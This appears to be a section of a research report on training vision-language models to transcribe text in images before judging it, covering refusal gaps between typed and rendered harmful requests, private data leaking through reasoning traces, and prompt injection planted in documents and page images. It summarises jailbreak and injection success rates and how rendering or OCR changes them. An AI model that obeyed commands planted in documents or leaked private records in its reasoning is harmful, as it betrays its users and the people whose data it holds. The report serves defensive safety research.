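The main advantage of a single trained model is that the same visual system produces the transcript and the answer. This makes it less likely to answer words that its transcript missed, although it can still omit words and act on them. It can also use the picture around the words. "How do I use this?" is a harmless transcript, but the right response depends on whether the words appear beside a coffee machine or a weapon. Training can also adjust reading and judging together, which may be part of why the SafeCap model did so much better than a text-only model working from its captions.

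A single model that both transcribes and judges doesn't leave a reliable record of why it refused, because the image may have influenced the verdict in ways that the transcript doesn't show. A separate judge receives only the transcript and the typed prompt, so a developer can run it again on the same text, change one word and see whether the verdict changes. Retraining a single model can also alter both its reading and its judgement, so the developer has to test both again.

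Developers can combine the two approaches. Gou and colleagues used ECSO to write safe responses for about 3,000 training examples, then fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on them. This model was safer than one trained on the dataset's original human-checked responses, but in most categories it was less safe than the untuned model running ECSO. A transcribe-first model could also send its transcript to an independent text-only judge before the user sees an answer. The developer could then check the judge's verdict, but this would require another model call, and the judge would still miss any harmful words the first model failed to transcribe.

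## Whether typed and rendered requests end up refused alike

Transcribe-first training will close the gap in refusal rates between typed and rendered requests only if the model writes a transcript nearly every time, copies the important words correctly, and then refuses the transcribed request as reliably as a typed one. No experiment so far has trained a model on verbatim transcripts and then measured this gap. Some trained models to write captions, some only prompted for a transcript, and others compared typed and rendered requests without a transcript.

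### The expected refusal rate

Take a large set of harmful rendered requests. The model transcribes a share *t* of them, and a share *q* of those transcripts keep the meaning of the request. After a good transcript, the model refuses at rate *r*, the same rate as for typed requests. After a transcript that loses the meaning, it refuses at a lower rate *m*. When it skips the transcript, it refuses at rate *d*. Adding up these cases gives

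$$\text{refusal rate on rendered requests} = t\,[\,qr + (1-q)\,m\,] + (1-t)\,d$$

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model refuses 97% of typed requests and transcribes every image. Its transcripts keep the meaning 95% of the time, and it refuses 20% of the requests whose meaning is lost. It then refuses 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.2 of the rendered requests, or about 93%, which is about 4 points below the rate for typed requests. If it transcribes only 90% of the images and refuses 60% of the requests in the rest, the rate for rendered requests falls to about 90% and the gap grows to about 7 points.

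Subtracting the formula from *r* shows where the gap comes from:

$$\text{refusal gap} = t\,(1-q)(r-m) + (1-t)(r-d)$$

In the second example, bad transcripts contribute 3.5 points to the gap in refusals and skipped ones contribute 3.7, so skipping one transcript in ten widens the gap about as much as garbling one in twenty. The gap in refusals can overstate the gap in harm, though, because a model that misreads a request may give a useless or harmless answer.

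Transcribing can also lower the refusal rate. It raises the rate only if *qr* + (1 − *q*)*m* is greater than *d*. With the values above, if a model refuses 60% of rendered requests without transcribing them, transcripts need to keep the meaning only 52% of the time to raise that rate. If the model already refuses 95%, transcripts have to keep the meaning more than 97% of the time.

The formula assumes that a model treats its own transcript like a user's words. This may not hold in one-pass transcription. If the model in the first example refused only 85% of the requests it copied correctly, the gap would grow from 4 points to 15.

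Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 gives a reason to check this assumption. The model resisted misuse better than Sonnet 4.6 did, but was slightly more susceptible to "prefill", where someone else writes the beginning of the model's reply. Except in two-pass transcription, a transcript also sits at the start of the reply, although the model writes it itself and it repeats a question instead of beginning an answer.

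### How often models refuse without a transcript

The value of *d* varies widely. Li and colleagues, who searched for the neurons behind refusal, also measured how often their ten models refused 472 harmful requests in different forms. They did not train or prompt the models to transcribe. For the rendered version, the typed prompt described the image as showing an activity and asked for the steps to perform it.

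| Model | Typed | Typed, with a blank image | Rendered, with the neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 85.2% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 95.6% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 98.5% | 95.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8% | 97.0% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 98.3% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5% | 98.3% | 93.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 91.2% | 89.2% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9% | 90.9% | 87.1% |
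| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 98.2% | 99.5% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 71.8% | 61.7% |

Several of these models already refuse nearly every rendered request. For Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B, an imperfect transcript could hardly raise the refusal rate and might lower it. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking has much more room to improve, but it refuses only 79% of the requests even when they are typed.

Subtracting the last column from the first does not reliably measure the refusal gap, because the typed and rendered requests differ in more than format. The typed version asks the harmful question itself, while the rendered version adds an instruction to list steps for a "scene" that is really a block of text. A model might respond differently because of that instruction rather than because of the image.

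The choice of requests also raises the refusal rates for typed requests. Li and colleagues started with 992 requests and kept only those that at least eight of the ten models refused when typed. Refusal rates would probably drop on almost any other version of the same requests, including a typed paraphrase. The scoring may instead raise the refusal rates for rendered requests, because the judge counted vague non-answers as refusals. A model that replied that it saw only text and no activity might have scored as refusing.

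Adding a blank image to the typed requests also changes the gap in refusal rates between typed and rendered requests. For Qwen3-VL-2B, the gap seems to be 13 points without the blank image and 23 with it. Gemma-4-31B seems to refuse rendered requests 5 points more often than plain typed ones, but only 1 point more often when the typed requests include a blank image.

### Typed attacks that fail as images

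Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, come closer to a matched test. They gave four models the same 1,000 adversarial prompts as typed text and as images of black text on a white background, in twelve font sizes. Each image came with a typed request to follow the instructions in it. They measured attack success rather than refusals, and again no model transcribed the text first.

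| Model | Attack success, typed | Attack success, rendered at the most effective font size |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 21.6% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 85.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9% | 48.2% |

GPT-4o and Claude were safer when the prompts were rendered. Song and colleagues found the reverse for Claude Sonnet 4.5, probably in large part because they used different prompts. Claude fulfilled none of their typed prompts, so rendering could not lower the attack success rate. The 1,000 prompts here came from a collection of attacks that already worked on many models as text.

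Some of those attacks depend on the exact characters. About a fifth of the prompts contained strings that an automatic search had found to weaken refusals. On GPT-4o, these prompts succeeded 76% of the time when typed but 5% when rendered in a medium-sized font. The image presumably preserves the meaning of the request without reproducing the text tokens that made the string effective.

A faithful transcript could restore those tokens. If GPT-4o then treated the transcripts like typed prompts, the success rate of attacks on it would rise from about 8% towards 36%. The model would treat typed and rendered requests alike, as modality-invariant refusal requires, but it would be less safe.

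*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares responses to the same moral dilemmas presented as text, as captions and as images. In one set, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 1.06% of the text versions, 1.03% of the captions and 0.51% of the images. The caption rate was close to the text rate, as would be expected if transcribing an image led the model to treat it like text. But the dilemmas were not harmful requests, and the gap between images and the other two forms was only about one refusal per 200 dilemmas.

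### What trained captioning achieved on FigStep

Ma and colleagues came closest to testing transcribe-first training when they evaluated SafeCap's caption training on FigStep. The table gives the share of safe responses.

| Model | Answers directly, before training | Captions first, before training | Captions first, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 64.4% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | 36.0% | 35.8% | 84.0% |
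| Qwen3.5-2B | 43.6% | 37.8% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3.5-2B-Base | 32.4% | 50.2% | 39.6% |

Training made both 4B models much safer on written requests but did little for the 2B models. Asking the 4B models for a caption without training them barely changed their results, so the gain came from learning to use the caption, not just from writing one.

The drop for Qwen3.5-2B-Base, from 50.2% to 39.6%, is mostly an artefact. A FigStep image includes an empty numbered list for the model to fill in. Before training, this model often just described the blank list, and the judge counted that as safe. After training, 81 of the 500 responses went from safe to harmful, and for 66 of those the earlier response had only described the list. If those 66 had not counted as safe, the starting score would have been about 37%, slightly below the score after training. The model seems to have learned to carry out the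 task but not when to refuse it.

Other training methods on the same data helped Qwen3.5-4B-Base much less than SafeCap did. After preference training, the model scored 37.2% on FigStep when it captioned first. It averaged 41.4 across all five safety benchmarks, compared with 43.2 after supervised fine-tuning and 59.4 after SafeCap. When Ma and colleagues used the SafeGRPO data set instead, SafeCap averaged 55.1 and SafeGRPO 41.3, again with captions. SafeCap differs from these methods in its reward as well as its captions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of captioning.

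The caption itself seems to help the trained model. The published averages imply that SafeCap's version of Qwen3.5-4B-Base gave safe responses to about 54% of FigStep requests when it answered directly, 30 points lower than when it captioned first. Part of the gap may exist because SafeCap never trained the model to answer without a caption.

The overall benefit is less clear for a model that already has ordinary safety training. Qwen3.5-4B averaged 57.00 across the five benchmarks when it answered directly before training, and 57.06 when it captioned first after training. Its FigStep score rose by 22 points, but its score on VLSBench, where the model has to infer the danger from what the image shows, fell from 78.1 to 61.0. Qwen3.5-2B did worse overall, falling from 51.2 to 46.0. Captioning may therefore work well for written requests without being a good replacement for how a model already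 handles other images.

These results do not show whether the models refused typed and rendered requests equally often, because Ma and colleagues did not report how the models responded to the same requests when typed. A response could also count as safe without being a refusal. Late in training, the model refused only 55% of FigStep requests, but about 84% of the fully trained model's responses were safe. Many of the safe responses must have avoided harmful help in some other way, for example by offering general advice.

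### The words or the extra step

The extra step of writing a transcript might make a model more cautious, whatever the transcript contains. Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) found an effect of this kind in *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety*. Before giving a model a harmful request from MM-SafetyBench, they had it solve a harmless visual puzzle by calling an image tool, a program that processes a picture and returns the result. On 202 requests, attack success against Qwen3-VL-235B fell from 36.1% to 23.8%. Across the seven models tested, the drop ranged from 7 to 23 percentage points.

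The picture the tool returned made almost no difference to attack success, which was 25.7% when the researchers replaced the picture with white space or noise and 26.2% with an unsafe-looking picture. That difference is about as large as the variation between repeated runs of a smaller model. If a transcript worked the same way, its accuracy would hardly matter, and a developer could get the same benefit from any intermediate step.

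There are several reasons to doubt that this explains the transcription results. A transcript is text, and when the researchers replaced the tool call with an earlier text-only turn, attack success stayed between 35.6% and 38.1%. The tool effect is also small compared with the drop from 67% to 4% when Song and colleagues prompted the same model to transcribe and check degraded images, although the two teams used different requests. Writing something first was also not enough to make the SafeCap models safer, since untrained captions lowered the average safety of both models with ordinary safety training.

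The tool step also came before the harmful request and was unrelated to it, so the experiment can't show whether reading a request carefully helps a model refuse it. It does show that an unrelated step can shift refusals by more than the 4 to 7 points in the calculation above, so a fair test of transcription needs to control for this effect.

Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026), in *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, provide evidence that a model's ability to read the words affects whether it refuses. They altered images of harmful text so that models could read more of them, without adding any step before the answer. Of 50 images of tiny lettering, GPT-4o could not read 35 and refused 10 before the change. Afterward, it could not read 10, refused 28 and complied with one.

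More readable text did not always lead to refusal. On heavily blurred images, Claude Sonnet 4.5's empty responses fell from 39 to 14 after the change, but attack success rose from zero to 28%. On images with sideways text, Claude's refusals fell from 27 to 19 after the change, so it may have affected more than legibility.

Balakrishnan and Mendapara selected these 50 requests from those that had succeeded as typed text against both GPT-4o and Claude, which also complicates the result. GPT-4o therefore refused 28 images containing requests that it had fulfilled when typed, so the images made it more cautious than the text did. If it had transcribed the images and then judged the transcripts as typed requests, it might have complied with many of them.

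### Failures that carry over from text

Even with a perfect transcript, a model can only handle a rendered request as safely as it handles the same request typed. Recent models still vary in how they respond to typed requests. In OpenAI's announcement *Path to Astra*, for example, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a set of jailbreaks asking for help with cyberattacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

With these rates and the other values from the first example, the formula gives a refusal gap of about 3.6 points for GPT-6 Astra and 2 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. The less safe model has the smaller gap because it would have answered many of the requests even if they were typed, so bad transcripts turn fewer of its refusals into answers. Anyone comparing models by their refusal gap would need to report the typed refusal rate too.

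The strongest models probably refuse ordinary harmful requests far more often than they refuse jailbreaks. Anthropic, for instance, reports high rates of harmless responses when Claude Opus 5 receives a single harmful request, with little over-refusal. But developers publish less about rendered requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that combine disallowed text with images, in which GPT-6 Astra generally gave safe responses more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored lower for hateful content, but the difference was not statistically significant. The card's image section does not compare typed and rendered versions of the same requests, so it does not show how large any gap is.

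A developer could also raise *d*, the refusal rate when the model skips the transcript. Direct training can do this with little data, and MMAligner used it to raise FigStep refusals to 100% in four models. Mixing direct-training examples into transcribe-first training would reduce the number of harmful requests the model fulfils when it skips the transcript, but it would not help with requests that the model fulfils whether they are typed or rendered.

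### Harm that depends on the picture

Some requests are harmful only because of the combination of image and words. *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture of a rooftop with the typed words "I've always wondered what falling feels like". Neither is alarming alone, but together they suggest that the user may be thinking of suicide. The picture contains no writing, so a verbatim transcript would be empty.

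The team collected 8,187 pairs of real photographs and typed text. Human annotators labelled the image, the text and the combination separately as safe, borderline or unsafe. Models classifying the combination were about 90% accurate when the image and text were both clearly unsafe, but only 20% to 55% accurate when a safe image and safe text were unsafe together. In 34% of the errors on combined inputs, the model had classified both the image and the text correctly. It had failed to put the two together, so a more accurate description of the image would not necessarily have helped.

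Palaskar and colleagues also tried a prompt that had models assess the image, then the text, then the two together before giving a verdict, an order similar to that of transcribe-first training. On a scale where 100 is perfect, GPT-4o's score rose from 45.8 to 54.4 and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's rose from 42.3 to 51.4. Three stronger models changed by a point or less. The best score with either prompt was about 65, compared with 91 for people. The models were prompted to classify, with no transcript and no training, so these results are weak evidence of how often a trained model would refuse.

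Models seem able to refuse such inputs even when they fail to do so. In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), researchers took the internal signals that explicit harmful text produces and added them to risky combinations that a model had not refused. Adding the signals made the model more inclined to refuse both these combinations and harmless questions about images, though at some layers the effect was stronger for the risky inputs.

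A model that judges the transcript alone can also refuse harmless requests, such as when someone photographs a threatening letter and asks whether to report it to the police. When Li and colleagues paired images of harmful text with unrelated harmless questions, the ten models refused between 11% and 60% of the pairs. Palaskar and colleagues also found that models tended to label a combination unsafe if either part was unsafe. The training examples for a transcribing model would therefore need to include harmful text paired with legitimate questions, and the model would have to judge the typed prompt together with the transcript.

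### A matched experiment

The missing experiment would start with one model and a new set of perhaps 1,000 harmful requests, each with a harmless counterpart. The requests should not be filtered by whether a model refuses them, because that filter inflated the refusal rate for typed requests in the neuron study. The set should include both plain questions and jailbreaks, because rendering appears to affect them differently.

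The researchers would train three copies of the model on the same separate set of requests. The first would refuse or answer directly. The second would write a verbatim transcript, then a verdict and a response. The third would write a passage of similar length about something irrelevant, such as the image's colours and margins, before its verdict and response. If the third copy did as well as the second, the benefit would come from the extra writing step rather than from the transcribed words.

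Each copy would receive every request in three forms: typed, typed with a blank image, and rendered as an image with a short prompt to answer the question in it. The blank image should be the same size as the rendered one. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B refused 54% of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests with no image, 73% with a small blank image and 86% with a large one. Adding an equal number of text tokens instead of an image did not raise refusals above 54%. The system prompt should also stay the same, because telling Gemini 2.5 Flash to respond to the text of the request raised refusals of such requests by 10 percentage points, even with no image attached.

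Scorers would need to separate refusals from misreadings, harmless answers and harmful help. They would also record whether each response included a transcript and whether the transcript kept the meaning. These labels would provide measured values for *t*, *q*, *m* and *d*.

The analysis should compare requests one by one. Suppose a model refuses 60 out of 1,000 requests only when they are typed and 20 only when they are rendered. The gap is (60 − 20) / 1,000, or 4 points. If the split is instead 40 and 40, the gap is zero, but the model still treats 80 requests differently depending on their format. McNemar's test, which Zhang and colleagues used, checks whether the split is more uneven than would be expected by chance. A split of 60 to 20 would be very unlikely by chance. With only 100 requests and a split of 6 to 2, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 29% of the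 time, so studies using the small test sets common in this field could easily miss a gap of this size.

Models can also give different answers to the same prompt, even with settings meant to prevent this. Running the typed requests twice would show how many disagreements occur when the form doesn't change.

The researchers could learn most by altering the transcripts. They could replace each one with the exact original text before the model writes its verdict, which would set *q* to 1 and show how much of the gap comes from copying errors. They could then substitute a harmless sentence while leaving the harmful image in place. If refusals fell sharply, the verdict would depend on the transcript. If the refusal rate barely changed, the model would be judging the image directly or responding to the extra step. Finally, they could send the same transcript as a user's message in a new call without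 the image. A higher refusal rate there than when the model transcribes and judges in one pass would suggest that it treats its own words more leniently than a user's, though the researchers would have to repeat the call with the image attached to rule out the missing image as the cause.

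## What a written transcript exposes

A transcript is a copy of the words in an image, and people and software can search, copy and forward it more easily than the original. It can repeat harmful or private text, and it can turn a command in the image into text that the model follows. Most measurements of repeated text come from models reasoning about typed prompts, and the experiments on planted commands used transcripts that researchers supplied. None of these studies trained a model to transcribe images verbatim.

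### When a refusal comes too late

If the transcript is part of the visible reply, a chat service that displays words as the model writes them will show the whole transcript before the verdict, so users can read it even if the model then refuses.

Showing the user a transcript often does little harm. Someone who renders a question about reading a partner's messages as an image learns nothing from seeing the question again. The problem is greater when the image contains harmful information instead of a request for it. Suppose a user uploads a faded photograph of handwritten instructions for making a poison and asks what the page says. A full transcript would give them a legible copy, which is all the help they wanted, so refusing afterwards would achieve nothing.

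Private text is most exposed when the person reading the reply didn't supply the image. A hospital's assistant might have access to scanned case files, with instructions to tell each patient only about their own case. If it transcribes a page before deciding what it may disclose, the patient could see other people's names and diagnoses.

A service can hold back the reply until the model has judged the request, though users then wait longer to see anything. It can also put the transcript in a hidden reasoning trace and show only the answer.

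### What hidden traces contain

A hidden transcript still exists as text. The provider may log it, staff may read it when investigating a fault, and some services keep it in the conversation for the model to use later. Researchers have measured how much private text such traces hold, mostly in text-only models.

*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) gave six families of models a system prompt with three invented people's records and a rule that the logged-in user could see only their own. In the four families that can reason before answering, between 3% and 49% of complete replies, depending on the model, revealed protected information in the reasoning but not in the answer. Turning on reasoning lowered Qwen3 8B's leaks in visible answers from 55% to 42%, which would make the model seem more private to someone who checked only the answers.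 But with reasoning on, 65% of its replies leaked in either the answer or the reasoning.

Telling models to keep private details out of their reasoning has had little effect. Adding such an instruction did not significantly reduce hidden leaks in any model that Otroshi Shahreza tested. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) told eight reasoning models to write placeholders instead of personal details. Seven used a placeholder in at most about 1% of traces, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 5%. Between 19% and 78% of traces contained private data. In three-quarters of the leaks examined by hand, the model had recalled a detail it was asked about, for example by writing down the user's age while deciding whether to share it. A model trained to transcribe would copy such details by design, including ones irrelevant to the question.

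Asking for written steps can also make a model repeat private details more often. In *Safer Reasoning Traces*, Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) put personal details in a prompt and then asked six models for them, under a policy against repeating them. The average leakage rate rose from 52% to 86% with step-by-step reasoning. Llama 3.3 repeated social security numbers in 4% of tests without step-by-step reasoning and in all tests with it. These rates are much higher than ordinary use would produce, because every prompt asked for the private information.

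Hidden text can leak. Green and colleagues found that models accidentally continued their reasoning in the visible answer about 5.5% of the time. In about 25% of cases, adding an instruction to repeat the earlier reasoning revealed at least one private detail that a similar attack on the prompt had not. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that 4.9% of 6,708 published agent sessions contained real sensitive information in their hidden reasoning.

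Reasoning traces can also leak information in later turns. Otroshi Shahreza took conversations in which a model had included another person's record in its reasoning but not in its answer, removed the record from the prompt, and asked the model what it had found. Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 conversations and Apertus 8B in 2 of 22, while the other models almost never did. A transcript left in the conversation could leak text from an image in the same way.

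Even a refusal can reveal private information. When asked whether another person had a mental-health diagnosis, Qwen3 32B refused for 75% of people who had a psychiatric diagnosis and 25% of people who didn't. For most of the remaining people without a diagnosis, it answered with a plain "no", so a refusal was evidence of a diagnosis.

There is less evidence on how often harmful text appears in the trace but not in the answer. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 5,000 traces and answers from four models and labelled 46% of the traces and 45% of the answers unsafe. These rates should not be expected in normal use, because more than half of the prompts were harmful and two of the models had been edited to stop refusing. In one example, the unedited version of Qwen3-8B was asked about getting round a drug test, and it worked out detailed methods in its reasoning before refusing.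 A transcript that repeats only a request is less dangerous than that trace, but a transcript of a page of instructions could be just as dangerous.

Wu and colleagues also tested 18 safety filters on the prompts, traces and answers. Fourteen did best on prompts and worst on traces. WildGuard's F1 score, which is high only if a filter catches most unsafe text and rarely flags safe text, was 86 on prompts and 60 on traces. The best filter for traces, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, scored only 4 points lower on them than on prompts. A transcribed request resembles a prompt more than reasoning, so a developer might get better results by filtering the transcript separately instead of the whole trace.

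### Summarising, redacting or withholding the transcript

Most remedies are problematic because the model needs the exact words to judge a request. A developer who removes text before the model decides may remove the reason for refusing.

A summary can leave out words the judge needs and still expose text the developer wanted to hide. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never revealed passwords to unauthorized users in its answers, but the reasoning summaries that Google's API returned often included password information.

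Redaction replaces only the sensitive parts. Green and colleagues let models reason, replaced each private detail in the trace with a placeholder, and then had them answer. Privacy improved by about 3 percentage points on average, while the share of appropriate details that the models provided fell by 8 points. QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 became no more private, because they tended to take personal details from the original prompt. Redacting a one-pass transcript could fail for the same reason, since the model can still see the image.

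Redaction could also mislead a safety judge. A request to find where a named person lives may be harmless if the name belongs to a company's registered agent and harmful if it belongs to someone hiding from a former partner. If a placeholder replaces the name, the judge might not be able to tell which case it is.

The redacting tool has to find the private text first, which creates another opportunity to leak it. The study of published agent sessions found that models asked to anonymise a conversation often listed the sensitive values in their hidden reasoning. Ahrend and colleagues compared four kinds of filter, from simple pattern matching to a separate language model, and none worked best across all the models. During development, the language-model filter could repeat its instructions and write too much, which risked further leaks. They therefore restricted it to a fixed output format.

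A developer could have the model stop transcribing as soon as the text becomes harmful. This limits how much the model repeats, but the judge doesn't receive the rest of the text. If a leaflet quotes a threatening message and then explains how to report it, the judge might receive only the threat. Some of PRISM's captions are refusals to describe the image at all, which leave the judge with no transcript.

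Training the model to control what it writes in its reasoning looks more promising. Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, trained six small models on up to 3,000 examples that asked them to reason in a particular format, style or language. The examples contained no privacy instructions. The researchers also used separate sets of added weights to generate the reasoning and the answer. Scores on two privacy tests rose by about 22 points on average and 52 at most, though some models became less useful at the task. Similar training might teach a model to copy a request exactly but mask any card numbers in it. The models took only text, so this would need testing on images.

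The option that least impairs the judge is to give it the full transcript, hide that transcript from the user, and delete or redact it once the verdict is final. The developer then has a harder time reviewing a disputed refusal, because the log no longer shows exactly what the model read. Deleting the transcript also doesn't remove any of its text that the model repeats in its answer.

### Steering the first steps of reasoning

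Training a model to reason can weaken its safety. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty et al., 2026) compares Qwen2.5-VL with R1-Onevision, a version trained to reason in writing about images. On HADES, attacks succeeded 19% of the time against the original and 69% against the reasoning version. The researchers counted an attack as successful if harmful content appeared in either the trace or the answer, so some of the increase may come from the extra text in a long trace.

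Their defence, SafeThink, changes how the model generates text but not its weights. A separate safety model scores each reasoning step in the context of the earlier steps. If the score falls below a threshold, SafeThink discards the step, adds the phrase "Wait, think safely" and generates three possible replacements. On FigStep, this reduced attack success on OpenVLThinker from 49% to 4%. Across several models, average attack success fell from 44% to 5%, while accuracy on mathematical questions about images stayed at about 63.5%.

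SafeThink usually needed to steer only the first one to three steps, after which the model tended to continue safely by itself. Phrases without a safety cue, such as "Wait, think again", did not bring the reasoning above the threshold, and neither did generating up to 20 alternatives without a steering phrase. The researchers chose the phrase using examples from the same four benchmarks they tested it on, so it might work less well on other attacks.

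These findings raise the question of whether transcribing a harmful request first could push the model towards answering, since the transcript puts harmful words at the very start of the trace. This could happen if harmful text simply makes more harmful text likely. Ghosal and colleagues instead suggest that the early steps matter because they establish the model's intent and plan. On that account, the verdict should matter more than the transcript before it, because quoting a request does not establish a plan to fulfil it. The experiments did not test traces that open with a transcript. Song and colleagues' prompted defence is somewhat reassuring, because models that copied a harmful request and then checked it usually refused.

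SafeThink would need adjusting for such a trace. Its safety model might score an accurate transcript as unsafe, discard it, and steer the model towards a vaguer copy that is harder to judge. A developer could avoid this by scoring only from the verdict onward. The verdict would still come early for a one-sentence request, but it could come dozens of steps into the trace for a long scanned page. Ghosal and colleagues always allowed steering from the first step and varied when it stopped, so their results don't show whether steering works as well when it starts late.

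### Commands that become text

Transcribing embedded text is supposed to help a model refuse a user's harmful request, but in a prompt injection it may help the attacker. The planted command may be harmless in itself, such as an instruction to add a line to a summary, so the model can't rely on detecting harm. It has to recognise that the command came from a document and not from the user.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, planted commands in 191 documents and asked six models questions about the documents, giving each one once as text and once as page images. In the system prompt, they instructed the models to treat the document as untrusted. Some commands were to append a marker to the answer or put it in a special format, and others were to replace the answer with a fixed phrase.

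The result most relevant to transcription comes from a test of Qwen3-VL-8B on 89 of the documents, using only the commands to append or format. The model followed these commands 70.96% of the time when the documents were text and 1.11% when they were page images. When the researchers replaced the images with OCR transcripts, the rate rose to 41.80%, more than half the rate for the original text.

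Correcting OCR mistakes within the commands raised the rate by only about 3 points, too little to distinguish from chance. It raised how often the model reproduced the requested marker exactly by more, about 14 points. So the errors seem to have spoiled the output of some attacks more than they stopped the model from following the command.

Liu and colleagues supplied these transcripts as input in place of the images, which closely resembles two-pass transcription. They did not test a transcript that the model wrote itself, as in one-pass transcription. The model might treat a command in its own output as a quotation and ignore it, or it might give its own words more authority than a document's.

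The model can also obey a command it is supposed to copy. Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B a typed command to replace the answer and asked it to copy the command without obeying it. The model obeyed it in 89 of 90 cases. When the same kind of command appeared in images, the model copied it 76% of the time. A planted command could therefore disrupt the transcript before the model reaches its safety judgement.

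### Reading a command without following it

The models could read many of the commands in images that they didn't follow, so failure to read the page doesn't explain the low rate with images. When asked to transcribe the commands to append a marker, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite correctly copied 91% of them from the images. It also identified the requested action in 91%, but followed only 38% when answering the original question. GPT-5-nano copied 52% and followed none.

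A model might read a command when asked to copy it but overlook it when answering a question, so Liu and colleagues also changed the user's instructions while keeping the pages the same. When the user allowed the models to follow instructions in the document, Gemini carried out all the commands to append or format, and Qwen carried out many more than before. The commands were therefore legible enough to follow, and how the models responded depended on whether the user had authorised those commands.

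The protection did not cover every kind of command. The table shows the share of responses from four of the models that carried out the command.

| Model | Append, text | Append, image | Replace answer, text | Replace answer, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74% | 5% | 99% | 78% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78% | 0% | 30% | 1% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94% | 47% | 31% | 0.2% |

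Qwen usually obeyed a command to replace its answer even when the command was in an image, but the other models almost never did. Haiku 5.5 rarely obeyed either kind of command even as text, so transcription would remove much less protection from that model.

Larger lettering and sharper images each made Qwen more likely to replace its answer, by more than 25 points in some comparisons. The same changes would make a transcript more accurate. When the researchers put the command on a separate page and tried up to eight wordings, the gap between text and images in how often Qwen appended the exact target shrank from 37 points to 3. A low attack rate with one command is therefore weak evidence of how often an attacker who can try several would fail.

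Liu and colleagues then looked inside Qwen to find out why text and images differ. A language model uses attention to draw on information from other tokens. When the researchers blocked attention to the tokens that contained a typed command, the model stopped following it completely. Blocking the matching part of an image only reduced success at appending from 53% to 47%, and they had to block the whole page to stop the attack. The vision encoder had apparently spread information about the command across the page's visual tokens.

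A transcript would gather that information into a short run of text tokens. This may be one reason the OCR version was so much more effective than the image, though the blocking experiments did not include OCR transcripts. The transcript would also make the command easier to find and delete than it is in an image, where other visual tokens carry the same information.

### Turning untrusted text into images

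*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) proposes the opposite of transcription as a defence. Its method, Pictionary, leaves the system prompt and the user's request as text but renders documents, web pages and other untrusted text as images before the model sees them.

In a simple test with harmless instructions, six models followed an instruction almost every time, whether it came as text or as an image. When the text and the image gave conflicting instructions, such as to write about a cat and to write about a dog, every model followed the text more often. Claude Haiku 4.5 was about twice as likely to follow the text as the image, and Kimi-K2.6 was about 300 times as likely.

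Pictionary never increased attack success in tests of ten models with fixed attacks. The researchers then tried two automated methods that adapted their attacks to the defence, and seven human experts spent a total of 144 hours attacking it. The researchers pooled all the attacks and counted a task as compromised if any of them worked. The results below are for banking tasks.

| Model | Attack success, text | Attack success, rendered |
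|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |

The defence worked very well for Haiku, made little difference to the two models that already resisted most attacks, and failed for Gemini. It also lowered success rates on software tasks, by 10 points for GPT-5.4 mini and 9 for Haiku, because a single misread character can ruin an edit to a program. Kimi-K2.6 did equally well with both forms.

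Pictionary offers no protection when the untrusted material is already an image, such as a screenshot or a scanned letter. A model that transcribed every image before answering might also undo the defence by turning the rendered images back into text.

Training could weaken the protection even without a transcript. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models to follow ordinary instructions rendered as images. Success rates for commands planted in images rose by 13 to 19 points, even though the training data contained no attacks. Sun and colleagues' self-distillation, which trains a model to answer a rendered question as it would a typed one, might have a similar effect. The harmless examples in transcribe-first training might too, since they teach the model to answer questions written in images.

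This puts two safety goals in tension. To refuse rendered requests reliably, a model should treat their meaning as it would treat typed text, but to resist planted commands, it should not give words in an image the authority of a user's instructions. The goals are compatible if the model learns to track who is asking. A developer could include documents with planted commands in the training set and train the model to copy each command into the transcript without following it. Other examples could pair the same command with a typed prompt that tells the model to follow it.

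Giving the transcript only to a separate judge would also limit the risk. A planted command could still mislead the judge into a wrong verdict, but it would not reach the answering model as text.

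## What transcription costs in time and on ordinary documents

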